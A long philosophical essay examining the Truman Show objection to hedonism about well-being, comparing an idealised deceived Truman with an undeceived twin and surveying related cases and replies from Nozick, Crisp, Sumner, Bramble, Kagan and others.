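# The Truman Show Objection to Hedonism about Well-Being

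## Truman's life as a case against hedonism

The Truman Show objection is an argument against hedonism about well-being, the theory that how good a life is for the person living it depends only on that person's pleasure and pain. It takes its example from *The Truman Show*, Peter Weir's 1998 film about a man who has unknowingly lived since birth on a television set, among actors who pretend to be his family and friends. Suppose such a man is happy and never finds out the truth. His life feels exactly like that of a man whose family and friends are genuine, so hedonism implies that the two lives are equally good for the men who live them. Critics of hedonism think the second man is better off, and if they are right, hedonism is false.

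### Well-being, pleasure and experience

Well-being, in this debate, means how well a life goes for the person who lives it. Hedonists and their critics agree on this, and Matthew Silverstein, who defends hedonism in *In Defense of Happiness*, gives nearly the same definition. Heathwood, in *Happiness and Well-Being*, lists moral goodness, meaning and excellence as other ways a life can be good. He imagines a student, Korva, who comes to think that she ought to stop eating factory-farmed meat. In one future she carries on as before, enjoys her meals and her friends, and seldom thinks about it again. In the other she gives meat up, envies her friends their dinners, sees less of them, and becomes less healthy. Heathwood stipulates that the moral reasons favour giving up meat, so the second life is morally better even though the first is better for Korva. Likewise, a viewer who finds Truman's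 life undignified or pointless has not yet claimed that it is bad for him.

Hedonism about well-being is the view that only pleasure is good in itself for a person and only pain is bad in itself. "In itself" rules out things that are good only for what they bring. Heathwood gives the example of someone who wins the lottery and immediately loses every penny in a foolish investment. The win did them no good, so the value of winning must lie in what the money usually leads to. Hedonists likewise think love, knowledge and success are good for us to the extent that they bring pleasure or prevent pain. Alex Gregory points out in his handbook entry *Hedonism* (2015) that nausea, depression and an itch one cannot scratch are not strictly painful but plainly make a life worse, so a sensible hedonist counts every unpleasant feeling as pain. On the simplest version of hedonism, a person's well-being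 is their total pleasure minus their total pain (Buscicchi 2021, *The Nature, Value and Paradoxes of Pleasure*).

Much of hedonism's appeal comes from how well it fits ordinary cases. Headaches are bad for us and good food is good for us, and the way they feel seems enough to explain why. Gregory adds that it is very hard to think of a time when your life was going badly but you felt great. The Truman case is an attempt to describe a whole life that goes badly but feels great.

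Hedonism about well-being is a claim about what is good for people, and is distinct from psychological hedonism, the theory that people only ever act to gain pleasure or avoid pain. Jeremy Bentham held both views, but neither entails the other, because people do not always do what is good for them. The philosopher Stephen Law, in an undated essay for the John Templeton Foundation, tests psychological hedonism with a choice. You can give $100 to a charity and save several lives, or you can keep the money and take a pill that makes you falsely believe you gave it and feel pleased with yourself. Law would give the money away, even if the pill would make him happier. His choice is evidence against psychological hedonism but not against hedonism about well-being, since the pill might still have been the better option *for him*.

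Hedonism is a form of experientialism, the view that two lives alike in experience are equal in well-being. Experientialists need not think that pleasure is the only part of experience that counts. Kraut (2024) suggests that a life goes well through richer experiences than pleasure, including exploring ideas, feeling love for others and from them, and sensing that one has accomplished something. But a deceived man can feel loved as fully as anyone, so the Truman objection, though usually aimed at hedonism, threatens Kraut's view just as much.

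### Why the film's own Truman is a poor test

Truman Burbank, as Weir and his screenwriter Andrew Niccol present him, has much to be unhappy about. A television studio adopts him at birth and raises him in Seahaven, an island town inside a soundstage, while hidden cameras broadcast his life around the clock. Christof, the show's creator, controls nearly everything there. To stop Truman from leaving, Christof stages the death of Truman's father in a boating accident, which gives Truman a lasting fear of water, and the cast keep reminding him how dangerous travel is. Truman falls in love with Sylvia, an extra, who tries to tell him the truth and promptly loses her job. He marries Meryl, the woman the producers intended for him. The marriage is stilted and passionless, and he still dreams of Fiji, where he believes Sylvia has moved.

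Shortly before the show's thirtieth anniversary, a stage light falls out of the sky. Rain falls only on Truman, a radio transmission describes his movements, and the father he thought was dead reappears. Truman grows suspicious, tries and fails to leave, and confronts Meryl about their marriage. He eventually overcomes his fear and sails away. Christof creates a storm to capsize him, but Truman keeps sailing until his boat hits the wall of the soundstage.

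A hedonist can agree that much of what happens to Truman is bad for him. His grief for a father who is secretly alive, his fear of water, his longing for Sylvia and his mounting suspicion are all unpleasant, so hedonists count them all against his well-being. When a viewer judges that Truman would have been better off growing up happily in a real town, the hedonist agrees on these grounds. The film easily leads writers to rely on Truman's unhappiness in this way. Mere Orthodoxy's *When Christoff Meets Pope Leo*, for example, argues that artificial surroundings could not sustain his flourishing, but the signs of failure it lists are the scepticism, cynicism, agitation and depression that grew as he realised what was going on. Hedonists already accept that such unhappiness is bad for him.

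The plot also makes a fair comparison difficult. Isolating the effect of the deception requires a second man whose life feels the same as Truman's and who is not deceived. But anyone who shared all of Truman's experiences would see a stage light fall from a clear sky and sail his boat into a wall painted as the horizon, so his town would not be what it seems either.

### Idealised Truman and his undeceived twin

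The argument therefore needs a happier and less observant man. Idealised Truman grows up on the same set with the same sort of cast, but nobody stages a drowning or teaches him to fear the sea, no stage lights fall, and he comes to love the woman the producers chose. The actress who plays his wife keeps up the part for fifty years, and he dies in his sleep at eighty, sure that she loved him. He can have toothaches and dull afternoons, as long as he is happy on the whole and never suspects anything.

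Truman's undeceived counterpart lives in a small town that looks just like the set, with a wife who loves him and friends who like him.

Both men live for eighty years, and every experience in one life has an exact match in the other, where "experience" means how things seem and feel from the inside. In this sense, a kiss from a loving wife and a kiss from an actress pretending to be one are the same experience if the man being kissed could never tell them apart. Since the experiences match, so do the pleasures and pains, moment by moment and in total. The differences all lie outside the two men's minds. Unlike his twin, Truman lives among people who are acting, is wrong about his marriage, his friendships and the kind of place he lives in, and has his life arranged by a producer.

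Law makes essentially this comparison. He calls hedonism about well-being "pragmatic hedonism", and he imagines a double of Truman who really does live in such a town with such an adoring wife. The two men's worlds are indistinguishable from the inside. He argues that if pragmatic hedonism were true, the two lives would be equally good, yet the life in which the wife's love is real is "surely far better". Law describes Truman's existence as idyllic until the clues begin to appear, which makes it happier than it is in the film, but this doesn't affect the comparison because he stipulates that the two lives feel the same.

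### The argument in steps

Law's reasoning, with idealised Truman in place of the film's, comes to this:

1. Idealised Truman's life and his twin's life contain equal pleasure and equal pain.
2. If hedonism is true, two lives that contain equal pleasure and equal pain are equally good for the people who live them.
3. The twin's life is better for the twin than idealised Truman's life is for idealised Truman.
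4. So hedonism is false.

The argument is valid, meaning that the conclusion must be true if the first three steps are. If *W* is the well-being in a life and *H* is its pleasure minus its pain, hedonism in its simplest form makes *W* depend only on *H*. By step 1, *H*(Truman) = *H*(twin), so a hedonist must accept that *W*(Truman) = *W*(twin). But by step 3, *W*(twin) > *W*(Truman). These can't both be true, so anyone who accepts steps 1 and 3 must reject the theory. Replacing "contain equal pleasure and equal pain" with "are alike in experience" gives a parallel argument against experientialism.

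Step 1 is true by stipulation. Probably no cast could keep up such a deception for eighty years, but that does not help the hedonist much, because hedonism is a theory of what is good in itself for a person and ought to give the right answer about any life we can coherently describe, however unlikely. Step 2 applies the definition of hedonism, at least for a hedonist who counts only the amounts of pleasure and pain.

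That leaves step 3, which is a judgement about a case rather than a stipulation or a definition. Nearly the whole dispute is about whether to trust that judgement.

Philosophers of well-being often rely on judgements like this. Heathwood describes the method as comparing "minimal pairs", two cases that differ only in the thing being examined. To test whether health is good in itself, he imagines Giles, who falls into a coma after an accident and dies two days later. Apart from his damaged brain, Giles's body is in perfect health. In a second version, one of his kidneys is also slightly bruised. Heathwood finds it clear that Giles is no better off without the bruise, and concludes that health is good for us only because of what it usually brings.

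Truman's life differs from his twin's in sincerity, true belief and freedom from the producer's control all at once. This doesn't weaken the case against hedonism, because a hedonist has to hold that none of these differences, alone or in combination, affects well-being in itself. But the comparison doesn't show which of them matters, so someone who accepts step 3 may still not know whether Truman's loss is a loss of love, of knowledge or of freedom.

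Step 3 is also more modest than Law's "far better", since it requires only that the twin's life be slightly better than Truman's. It does not imply that Truman's happiness is worthless, or that any true life is better than any false one. Law allows that a pleasant illusion might be preferable to a miserable reality.

Critics of hedonism mostly support the objection by describing a life and inviting the reader to agree. LSE's *Knowing What's Good for You* does this without the film, using the example of Delphine, a happy woman who is being deceived by someone she loves. Her life feels good, but we would pity her rather than envy her, and the conclusion is that her life contains something bad for her. Law extends the idea to a person whose online friend is secretly an AI system. He thinks most of us would judge the time spent on that friendship wasted, even if we had never discovered the deceit.

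Law also offers something more like a reason, which is that people value real relationships and achievements and not merely convincing illusions of them. This is plausible, but it does not establish step 3. People value many things besides their own well-being, as Gregory observes in *Hedonism*, and the well-being of others is an obvious example. In Law's own charity example, he would rather save lives than falsely believe that he had saved them, but this does not show that saving them would be better for *him*. Similarly, Truman might care a great deal about whether his wife loves him, but it does not follow that her love, apart from any effect on his experience, makes his life go better for him. Step 3 needs the further judgement that the deception is a loss to Truman himself, which Law evidently accepts and a hedonist will reject.

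### Other uses of the film

Philosophers seldom name *The Truman Show* when they argue about hedonism. Gregory's entry uses Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give a person any experiences they liked, and Shelly Kagan's businessman, who is content only because he does not know what his family and colleagues think of him. It never mentions the film. Buscicchi has a chapter on arguments that, like the Truman argument, compare lives identical in experience, and builds it around cases from Eden Lin, Rowland and Kagan. Law's essay is unusual in comparing Truman with a double who is not deceived.

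Other writers use the film for related purposes. Joe Carlsmith, in an essay on why one might care about contact with reality, mentions it in passing to help picture a simulated world in which crude data structures take the place of the actors. An article in Philosophy Now uses it to illustrate Descartes's problem of how we can know that we are not utterly deceived, which concerns knowledge rather than well-being.

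The use of Truman closest to Law's is in a textbook on happiness, Mulnix and Mulnix's *Happy Lives, Good Lives* (2015), which takes him as one of its examples. The study questions in Broadview Press' *Chapter Two* ask students to decide whether Truman was happy before he learned that his life was a sham, and to weigh "two conflicting intuitions" that his case raises. The puzzle here is whether happiness is only a state of mind or something that a deceived man could lack without noticing. The Truman objection does not depend on the answer. It assumes only that idealised Truman feels as good as his twin, whatever we call the feeling. The question it raises is whether feeling equally good is enough for equal well-being.

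### Why Truman's decision to leave is a separate matter

At the end of the film, Truman finds a door in the wall of the soundstage. Christof speaks to him directly, reveals the truth about the show, and urges him to stay, claiming that the world outside has no more truth in it than Seahaven. Truman bows to his audience and walks out, and viewers around the world cheer. His choice may seem to be the argument against hedonism, because it appears to show that a real life is worth more than a pleasant fake one.

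But Truman no longer faces that choice by the time he reaches the door, because he knows about the cameras and the actors, and the discovery has already spoiled his happiness. If he stayed, he would be living among people he knew were pretending. A hedonist can say that leaving was sensible, because life on the set had become unbearable and Sylvia was somewhere outside.

Truman's life outside the show might not go well. An article in Bright Lights Film Journal suggests that he could become a joke or a constant object of pity, with thirty years of habits to unlearn and no guarantee that his relationship with Sylvia would last. If so, a hedonist might conclude that leaving was a mistake, though that verdict depends on a forecast of his future pleasures and pains. Even if he left expecting to be less happy, his choice would show what he wanted, which is not the same as what was good for him,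 as the charity and pill cases illustrate. Idealised Truman never finds the door, so the argument has to rest on a judgement about his life as a whole by people who know what he does not.

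## What comparison with other deceived lives shows

Philosophers who argue against hedonism in this way mostly use deceived lives other than Truman's, and the differences between the cases help to show what a happy but deceived person might be missing. Shelly Kagan's deceived businessman dies content, convinced that his family loves him, his community respects him and his company is a success. Petersen (2008), in *What is it for a Life to go Well (or Badly)?*, retells the case in more detail. The man's wife cheated on him, his children were nice to him so that they could borrow the car, and his neighbours feigned respect because he sometimes gave to charity. His business partner had been embezzling for some time, and the company would soon go bankrupt.

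Delphine, the happy but deceived woman in Guy Fletcher's LSE essay, is closer to Truman. The police are watching her because they mistook her for someone else, and her husband and all her friends are undercover officers.

Robert Nozick's experience machine, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), replaces a person's surroundings as well as the people in them. Neuropsychologists stimulate the brain of someone floating in a tank, so that the person has the experience of writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick asks whether you would plug in for life, knowing that you would forget having done so. In his 1989 retelling, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* quotes, the machines come from "friendly and trustworthy beings from another galaxy". Kieran Setiya describes a victim who doesn't know she has been plugged in, and thinks that nobody would want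 such a life for a person they loved, because she is "imprisoned in a vat, alone forever, duped". Asking what you would wish for a loved one directs attention to that person's good. But calling her "imprisoned" and "duped" is also a complaint about how someone has treated her, and a hedonist can share that complaint.

| Case | Surroundings | Other people | Consent | Do the deceivers mean well? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
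| Idealised Truman | Solid, but a set | Present, insincere | No | Doubtful: his life is their programme |
| Delphine | Real | Present, insincere | No | They do not care about her |
| Deceived businessman | Real | Present, insincere | No | No |
| Nozick's machine | Simulated | Absent | Yes, then forgotten | Yes, in the 1989 version |
| Unwitting victim in a vat | Simulated | Absent | No | Unstated |

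In his essay for the John Templeton Foundation, Law likens Truman's set and cast to an experience machine because they give him a pleasant illusion that he takes for reality. The comparison is right about their effect on Truman, but unlike someone in an experience machine, he can swim in real water and eat real food, and the woman pretending to love him is physically present.

### Comparing two lives instead of choosing one

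Nozick presented his case as a choice for the reader and expected most readers to refuse the machine. Hawkins (2016), in *The Experience Machine and the Experience Requirement*, spells out the argument this suggests: if experientialism were true, most people would want to sign up, but they don't, so experientialism is false.

People may refuse the experience machine for many reasons unrelated to how good life in the tank would be for them. They may doubt that the machine will work or keep working. They may have children to look after, and although Nozick told readers to assume that nobody needs their help, it is hard to stop thinking about one's family. Hawkins would refuse because she wants to know what becomes of the people she loves, whether or not knowing is good for her. Unease about tanks and electrodes may also play a part, as may status quo bias, the tendency to overvalue what one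 already has. Telling people to consider only self-interested reasons doesn't help much because, as Hawkins points out, deciding which reasons are self-interested requires a theory of well-being, which is what is in dispute.

In *How to Use the Experience Machine*, Lin (2015) appeals to judgements about how good two lives are when they feel exactly the same, rather than asking who would or should plug in. As Weijers and Nicholls (2018) describe the scenario, A lives in the real world, while B has identical experiences in a machine and nobody cares about him or depends on him. Lin's premises are that A has more well-being than B, and that A would not have more if hedonism were true.

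Roger Crisp proposed a comparison of this kind in 2006, and Hawkins retells it as a story about twins. Molly has a wonderful life in the real world and dies content at a hundred. Neuropsychologists take her sister Polly just after birth and connect her to a machine that gives her every experience Molly has, and she dies equally content.

This comparison avoids the worries about choosing to enter the machine. Both lives are over, and the machine ran for a century without breaking down, so there is no risk to weigh. Polly did not desert anyone to enter it. The reader isn't entering a machine either, so they have no motive to refuse out of fear of it or attachment to their present life. The question is also narrower. Hawkins's students often object to Nozick that the machine might be a good option for a homeless orphan with no prospects, and someone who thinks Molly's life better than Polly's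 can agree. Lin thinks the comparison gives us some reason to reject hedonism but does not decisively rule it out.

The argument from idealised Truman already has this form. Its first step stipulates that two lives feel the same, and its other two premises are Lin's, applied to different people. Kagan's businessman example also has this form if we compare him with a man who is right about his family and his company. Weijers and Nicholls think this makes Lin's version almost redundant, though they also object to all such comparisons because one life gains contact with reality without losing any pleasure.

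Moral judgement can still affect these verdicts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer's worry that readers may prefer a life outside the machine because it is morally better, since only that life contributes to the world. This worry applies less to Truman than to Polly, because if he pulls a drowning extra out of the water, the extra really survives. But the people around him treat him badly, and anger at them may affect our view of how his life went. A hedonist could attribute the verdict on Polly to her uselessness to others and the verdict on Truman to the wrong done to him, but would then need two explanations where the critic has one.

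### Whether unreality matters

In *Hedonism, the Experience Machine, and Virtual Reality*, Crisp compares two experience machines. Nozick's, as he describes it, plays back experiences that others have had, so the person on it has no true relationships, achievements or autonomy. Crisp imagines a more sophisticated machine that connects many people to a single virtual world, where they make choices, form friendships and achieve things together. Deep friendships there may be worth no less than friendships in the real world. Crisp argues that climbing a virtual Kilimanjaro is an achievement too, because the mountain is as independent of the climber as the real one and climbing it takes the same planning and skill. He comes to doubt that it matters to well-being whether a world is real or virtual. He thinks that if hedonism is wrong, it is because it leaves out values other than pleasantness,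 and that philosophers could make that point without the machine.

Truman's surroundings are physical but his relationships are false, which is the reverse of life in Crisp's virtual world. If contact with physical reality were what mattered, Truman would be nearly as well off as his twin, and the people in Crisp's world would be badly off. That seems backwards, at least to anyone who finds the Truman case persuasive, because the people in Crisp's world have one another while Truman has nobody.

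It may also matter whether the people in the virtual world know that it is virtual. A commenter on Crisp's post argues that the machine was always a case about truth, and that a virtual world is harmless as long as its inhabitants can tell what it is. Crisp replies that anyone who thinks knowledge matters can argue for it more simply, by comparing two people with equal net pleasure, only one of whom knows a great deal. This is fair, but it doesn't settle whether a shared virtual world would seem as harmless if everyone in it thought it was real.

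### Giving back what Truman lacks

Truman lacks several things that his twin has. One way to find out which of them matter is to give them back one at a time, keeping his experience the same where possible.

Suppose the actress falls in love with Truman in the third year of their marriage, but never tells him that the producers hired her. His town is still a set, and everything feels the same to him. His life now seems much better, though perhaps not as good as his twin's. Some people will doubt that a woman can love her husband while lying to him every day for forty-seven years. If they are right, she cannot love Truman unless he knows at least some of the truth.

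Now suppose that she never loves him, but the producers let him direct his own life. Truman can take any job and court anyone he likes, but the cast keep acting, so any woman he chooses will be pretending to love him. This seems to help him less. The businessman presumably chose his own wife and career, and his life still seems sad. Consent makes little difference either. If Truman had agreed at eighteen to let the producers erase his memory and continue the show, he would have less to complain about, but his wife still would not love him.

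Truman can achieve some things even on the set. If he builds a boat that floats, he has used real skill. He lacks the achievements that depend on other people. If he sells insurance, his customers are extras and his promotions are scripted. Genuine customers would make his career a real success, which is worth something, but it is hard to believe this would matter to him as much as a genuine marriage. Real success at work might matter more to the businessman, who gave his life to a company that is about to collapse.

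Knowledge is harder to test, because telling Truman the truth about his wife would change his experience. We can make some of his less important beliefs true without his noticing, for example by moving the production to a real coast, where the sea continues past the horizon. This hardly seems to benefit him. Hawkins similarly sees little value in knowing how many ants live in her backyard, and thinks that only some knowledge is good for us, if any is.

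To test whether important knowledge contributes to well-being, we have to let the experience vary and hold only the pleasure equal. A Truman might learn everything at thirty, not mind, and be as happy as before. If his life is better than that of the Truman who never learns, this counts against hedonism but not against experientialism, since the two lives no longer feel the same. The husbands in *The Stepford Wives*, another of Law's examples, are in a somewhat similar position. They know that their wives are robots and prefer them that way, so they aren't deceived, but they aren't loved either. Law regards them as monsters, but they also murdered their original wives, which makes it difficult to judge how well their lives are going *for them*.

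If these judgements are right, love accounts for the largest part of Truman's loss. But they are only judgements about invented variations, and someone who cares more about truth may rank those variations differently.

### How rival theories explain the loss

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the standard division of theories into hedonist, desire and objective list theories. On a desire theory, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want, and whether they get it depends on how the world is, not on how they feel. In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, Derek Parfit supposes that he strongly wants other people not to deceive him. On what he calls the Success Theory, which counts only desires about one's own life, deception is bad for him even if he never suspects it. The theory would also count Truman's situation as bad for him, since he presumably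 wants his wife to love him and she doesn't.

This explanation works only if Truman has such desires. If he wanted only to *feel* loved, a desire theorist would have to agree with the hedonist that he is no worse off than his twin. Desire theories also have trouble with the opposite case. Fletcher pairs Delphine with Hillary, a scientist at a remote station who wants Leicester City to win the league, her peers to recognise her research, and readers to enjoy her self-published fiction. All of this happens, but she never hears about it and is very unhappy. A desire theorist has to conclude that Hillary is doing well.

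Hawkins (2015), in *Well-Being*, argues that philosophers have overlooked another explanation of the deceived cases. Suppose a woman wants something but has no separate desire to know whether she gets it. She may get it or not, and she may know the outcome or not, which makes four possible lives. A desire theorist ranks the two lives in which she gets it above the two in which she doesn't. Someone who values only knowledge of one's own life ranks the two lives in which she knows the outcome above the two in which she doesn't, even if she knows that she failed. Truman's life is in the lower pair on both rankings, because he fails to get what he wants and doesn't know it. So we can't use the judgement that he is worse off than his twin to decide which theory is right.

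An objective list theory holds that several things, usually including love, knowledge and achievement, are good for people whether or not they want them. This explains Truman's loss simply, and the explanation still applies if he only wants to feel loved. But a hedonist will ask why these things belong on the list, and if the answer is our judgements about people like Truman, the theory gives those judgements no further support.

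L. W. Sumner's theory is closer to hedonism. In *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996), he holds that well-being is authentic happiness. On his view, happiness involves both judging one's life to be good and feeling good, and it is authentic only if it is informed and autonomous. The information requirement rules out the happiness of people such as the businessman, who are content with a life they do not have. The autonomy requirement rules out the happiness of people such as the "hopeless beggar", who are content with very little because they have never had the chance to form their own values. Truman seems to fail the information requirement, and he may well fail the autonomy requirement too, since employees of a television studio taught him nearly everything he values.

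Hawkins reads the information requirement counterfactually, so that a man's happiness is informed as long as learning the truth would not undermine it. The verdict on Truman then depends on how he would react to the truth. Petersen imagines the businessman, once he knows everything, declaring either that his life was a farce or that they cheated him but his life was great anyway. Sumner thinks there is no right answer to how he should react. So Truman may have lost nothing if he would shrug off the news, but he is already worse off if it would devastate him.

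### Petersen's criticism of the information requirement

Petersen reads the requirement more strictly, to mean that happiness based on false beliefs about what matters to a person is not well-being at all. His main counterexample concerns misery. A stranger points a gun at your head, says he will kill you on the count of ten, counts to ten, and walks away. You have never felt worse, but the gun was a toy, and you would not have been frightened if you had known. Since your terror rested on a false belief, Sumner's theory seems to imply that you were not badly off during those ten seconds, which is hard to accept. The same problem arises when the film's Truman mourns a father who is still alive. Sumner could apply the requirement only to happiness, but he would need to explain why a false belief cancels the value of joy but not the badness of grief.

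In another of Petersen's cases, you have time to visit only one of two dying acquaintances. One would be delighted, because he would wrongly think that you like him. The other knows that you don't, and would enjoy the visit slightly. Sumner also believes that well-being is all that matters morally, so his views together imply that you should consider only the less deluded man. Petersen finds this implausible. Likewise, if Truman's happiness counts for nothing, an actor who cheers him up on a dull afternoon has done him no good.

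A weaker principle avoids this result and is all the Truman objection needs. On this principle, deceived happiness is worth something, but less than the same amount of informed happiness. Petersen notes that Sumner mentions this possibility, although accepting it would mean giving up the claim that information is *necessary* for well-being.

Petersen also complains that Sumner does not settle which verdict counts when a person changes their mind. A man might learn of the deception at fifty and judge that his earlier life had been bad, then decide at seventy, with the same information but different values, that it had been good.

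Petersen is not convinced that the businessman example refutes hedonism. Readers may find it hard to believe that nobody would ever let the truth slip, so they may be picturing the misery of finding out. They also don't know whether the businessman would want the truth. Petersen guesses that if the businessman preferred not to put his pleasant life at risk, more people would be reluctant to deny that it was going well.

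### What a deceived man would say on his deathbed

*Desire Fulfillment* (2004), a blog post on well-being, quotes an argument from the philosopher Doug Portmore that relies on the deceived man's own judgement. Portmore imagines himself as this man. As he lies dying, someone called Josh convinces him that his colleagues despise him, his business is in ruins, and his adulterous wife holds him in contempt. Portmore finds it much more plausible that he should conclude he was never as well off as he thought than that he was really well off until then. He also thinks that if only experience matters, he should be angry at Josh, but intuitively he should be angry at the people who deceived him.

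Suppose a stagehand tells idealised Truman the truth an hour before he dies. His last hour is dreadful, so his life no longer matches his twin's, and the argument has to concern the eighty years before it. Truman could easily say that those years were not what he took them for, and he seems unlikely to be angrier with the stagehand than with his wife, who deceived him.

The appeal to anger is the weaker half of the argument. People get angry about wrongs, and a hedonist can agree that the cast wronged Truman without agreeing that they made his life go worse. We can be angry with a burglar who broke in even if he found nothing to steal. The hedonist also doesn't have to be angry with the stagehand, who spoiled Truman's last hour but may have thought Truman had a right to know.

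Truman's lower estimate of his life is harder to set aside, because it is a judgement about how well off he was. The hedonist can reply that Truman makes it in great distress, having just lost every friend he thought he had, and is badly placed to remember how good his ordinary days had felt. A reader who signs as Conscious Robot takes the hedonist's side in the comments on *Desire Fulfillment*. He writes that if it came out three minutes after his death that his father had been a murderer, it would make no difference to him, because the delusion had been reality for him.

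We could try to remove Truman's distress by giving him a sedative along with the news. If he still says calmly that his life went worse than he had thought, then distress does not explain his verdict. But he might say instead that they fooled him and he had a wonderful life. Sumner would accept that verdict. Portmore needs it to be mistaken, but the hedonist and the critic already disagreed about that before the stagehand told Truman the truth.

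## The experience requirement and the hedonists' answers

Hedonists can defend their verdict on Truman by appealing to the experience requirement, the claim that something can benefit or harm a person only if it affects that person's experience. Bramble (2016), in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, thinks this requirement is the best reason to be a hedonist. If it is true, a secret that makes no difference to what Truman feels seems unable to harm him, but whether this follows depends on what "affects" means.

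### Two readings of the requirement

The weak requirement is that a benefit or harm must have some effect on experience. The deception of Truman meets it, because the set, the script and the cast cause nearly everything he sees, hears and feels. His life would have felt quite different if an ordinary family had adopted him. A critic can therefore accept the weak requirement and still hold that the deception harms him.

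The strong requirement, which Gregory calls the supervenience constraint, is that two people cannot differ in well-being unless they differ in experience. It implies that Truman and his twin are equally well off, but only because it restates experientialism, so a hedonist who relies on it needs some further reason to believe it.

Bramble's own argument moves from one to the other. He considers the view that a benefit must include both pleasure and something else, such as actual fame. A person who has both could lose the fame, never hear about it, and feel as pleased as before. This view counts the loss as a harm although the person's experience has not changed, so Bramble concludes that it violates the experience requirement. Similarly, suppose the twin's wife stops loving him in their tenth year and hides it perfectly. If "affects" means "makes a difference to", her change of heart cannot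 harm him. His friends could also secretly stop liking him without harming him, and through such changes he could end up in Truman's position without ever becoming worse off.

Hawkins describes an alternative, though she is undecided about it. On this view, facts outside the mind can be good or bad for a person, but only if the person knows about them. She imagines being a devoted parent whose children flourish largely because of how she raised them, but they live far away and cannot send news. It seems strange to her to say that their success benefits her. But if she runs a marathon and knows it, running it seems to be what matters, and her knowledge only gives her access to that good.

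This view implies that the indifference of Truman's wife does not harm him, because he doesn't know about it. But the twin knows that his wife loves him, so her love benefits him. Someone can therefore agree that what you don't know can't hurt you and still think that the twin is better off, because Truman lacks this good even if he suffers no harm. Bramble could object that the twin would lose this good, without feeling any different, if his wife secretly stopped loving him. That is true, but it is a problem only for someone who already accepts the strong requirement.

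### Looking for independent support

Many people feel that something that never affects a person's experience cannot benefit or harm them. Bramble shares this feeling, but he acknowledges that many others say they do not.

Gregory tries to show the appeal of the experience requirement with an example. His brother has moved to Australia, and the two cannot contact each other. In a single day the brother enjoys a party, breaks his arm, learns that he is dying of cancer, and then learns that doctors can treat it. It seems incredible that Gregory's own well-being rose and fell all day without his noticing. Parfit's *What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best* contains a similar case, in which a stranger Parfit once met is cured and Parfit never hears about it. Parfit denies that the cure makes his own life go better, but he concludes only that we should reject theories that count *all* of a person's desires.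 Truman's marriage is a large part of his life, whereas the stranger's cure is not part of Parfit's life and the brother's broken arm is at most a small part of Gregory's.

Gregory doubts that the experience requirement gives hedonism much support, since the two are so close that arguing from one to the other may be circular. He also examines a bolder argument. Its first premise is that something contributes to your well-being only if it is good for you, and its second is that something can be good for you only if you experience it as good. If "good for you" means "contributes to your well-being", the second premise assumes what the critic denies. If it means "good from your point of view", the second premise is more plausible but the first becomes controversial.

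Bramble offers an argument that does not depend on any judgement about deceived people:

1. If something could benefit or harm people without affecting their experience, it could do so after they were dead.
2. Nothing can benefit or harm people after they are dead.
3. So nothing can benefit or harm people without affecting their experience.

To support the second premise, Bramble points to Vincent van Gogh, Emily Dickinson and other artists who lived in loneliness and despair and became famous after they died. He argues that if posthumous success were good for them, such great success would mean that their lives were not so unfortunate after all, but their lives plainly were unfortunate. He allows that posthumous benefits might exist but always be slight, though he cannot think of a principled reason why they would be. To support the first premise, he asks why people should have to be alive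 to benefit from something if it does not have to affect their experience.

Critics can answer that question without mentioning experience. A dead man no longer has a marriage, even if his widow still loves him, because a marriage needs two living people. Hawkins observes that philosophers who list goods tend to talk of "having" or "possessing" them, which suggests that a person is more closely connected to these goods than to a wish that happens to come true. So a critic can agree that nothing benefits the dead and still think that Truman, who is alive and married, lacks something that his twin has. Bramble's argument is a bigger problem for desire theorists, because a desire for fame can be fulfilled a century after the person dies.

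### Accepting that the lives are equal

A hedonist can accept that Truman and his twin are equally well off. The cast may be wronging Truman, but what they hide does not affect his experiences, so it does not make his life worse *for him*. Hedonists who give this answer usually add that bias or moral disapproval explains why many people think otherwise.

Bramble imagines a machine that works out what you would have experienced in the real world and gives you exactly those experiences. He thinks plugging in would make no difference to your well-being, though he accepts that not everyone will agree. In his Philosophy Compass survey article, *The Experience Machine*, he finds it much more intuitive that two lives with identical experiences are equally good than that plugging in to Nozick's machine halfway through life would be best for someone. But elsewhere he says he has no clear intuition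 about such pairs of lives, mainly because he is tempted to think that a single stream of experience would mean a single person. This is hard to believe of Truman and his twin, who have separate bodies and separate wives.

Steven Cahn and Christine Vitrano argue in *Happiness and Ignorance*, an essay on the Blog of the APA, that happiness based on false beliefs is still genuine. They tell what they say is a true story about "Eve", an assistant professor who loves her job. The head of her department praises her but gives her so much committee work that she publishes only a couple of articles. When she comes up for tenure, the head does not support her and the university turns her down. Cahn and Vitrano think Kraut must say that Eve was never happy there, because he holds that living happily requires coming reasonably close to getting the important things one values. They reply that she was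 delighted with her job and had no wish to leave, and that later events cannot change how she felt. They add that everyone's happiness depends on some ignorance, such as not knowing what others say about them in private. They conclude that someone who never learns the truth remains happy.

Cahn and Vitrano's claim applies to idealised Truman, but it is a claim about happiness, and the Truman objection already grants that he is as happy as his twin. The claim supports equal well-being only if happiness is all that matters to well-being. Heathwood warns against assuming that anyone who is very happy also has a high level of well-being. The point about widespread ignorance also has less force when applied to well-being. It would be odd to conclude that hardly anyone is happy, but it would not be odd to conclude that most people's lives are slightly worse for them than they think.

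Perhaps the greatest difficulty with accepting that Truman and his twin are equally well off is that one extra good dinner would put Truman ahead. A hedonist then has to say that the twin, who has a loving wife and real friends, would have been better off with Truman's imitations of them and the dinner. The hedonist can point out that Truman's advantage is only as large as the pleasure of the dinner, but many people will doubt that he has any advantage at all.

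### Separating the man from his life

Kagan's work suggests how hedonists could agree that something is worse in Truman's case while denying that he is worse off. In *Me and My Life*, Kagan (1994) argues that philosophers have confused a person's being well off with that person's life going well, and suggests that different standards may apply to each. He had raised this possibility in an earlier paper, "The Limits of Well-Being", which is quoted in a blog post, *Welfare and the Good Life* (2005). In that paper, he claims that a person is nothing more than a body and a mind, but that the same claim is much less plausible about a person's life.

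As Hawkins sets out the argument, an improvement in well-being is a benefit, and a benefit must change the non-relational properties of the person who receives it, meaning those that do not consist in how they stand to other things. Getting sunburnt changes these properties, but becoming an uncle does not. Since a person is no more than a body and a mind, well-being can improve only through changes in one or the other. Kagan writes that without such a change, "there would be nothing in it for him."

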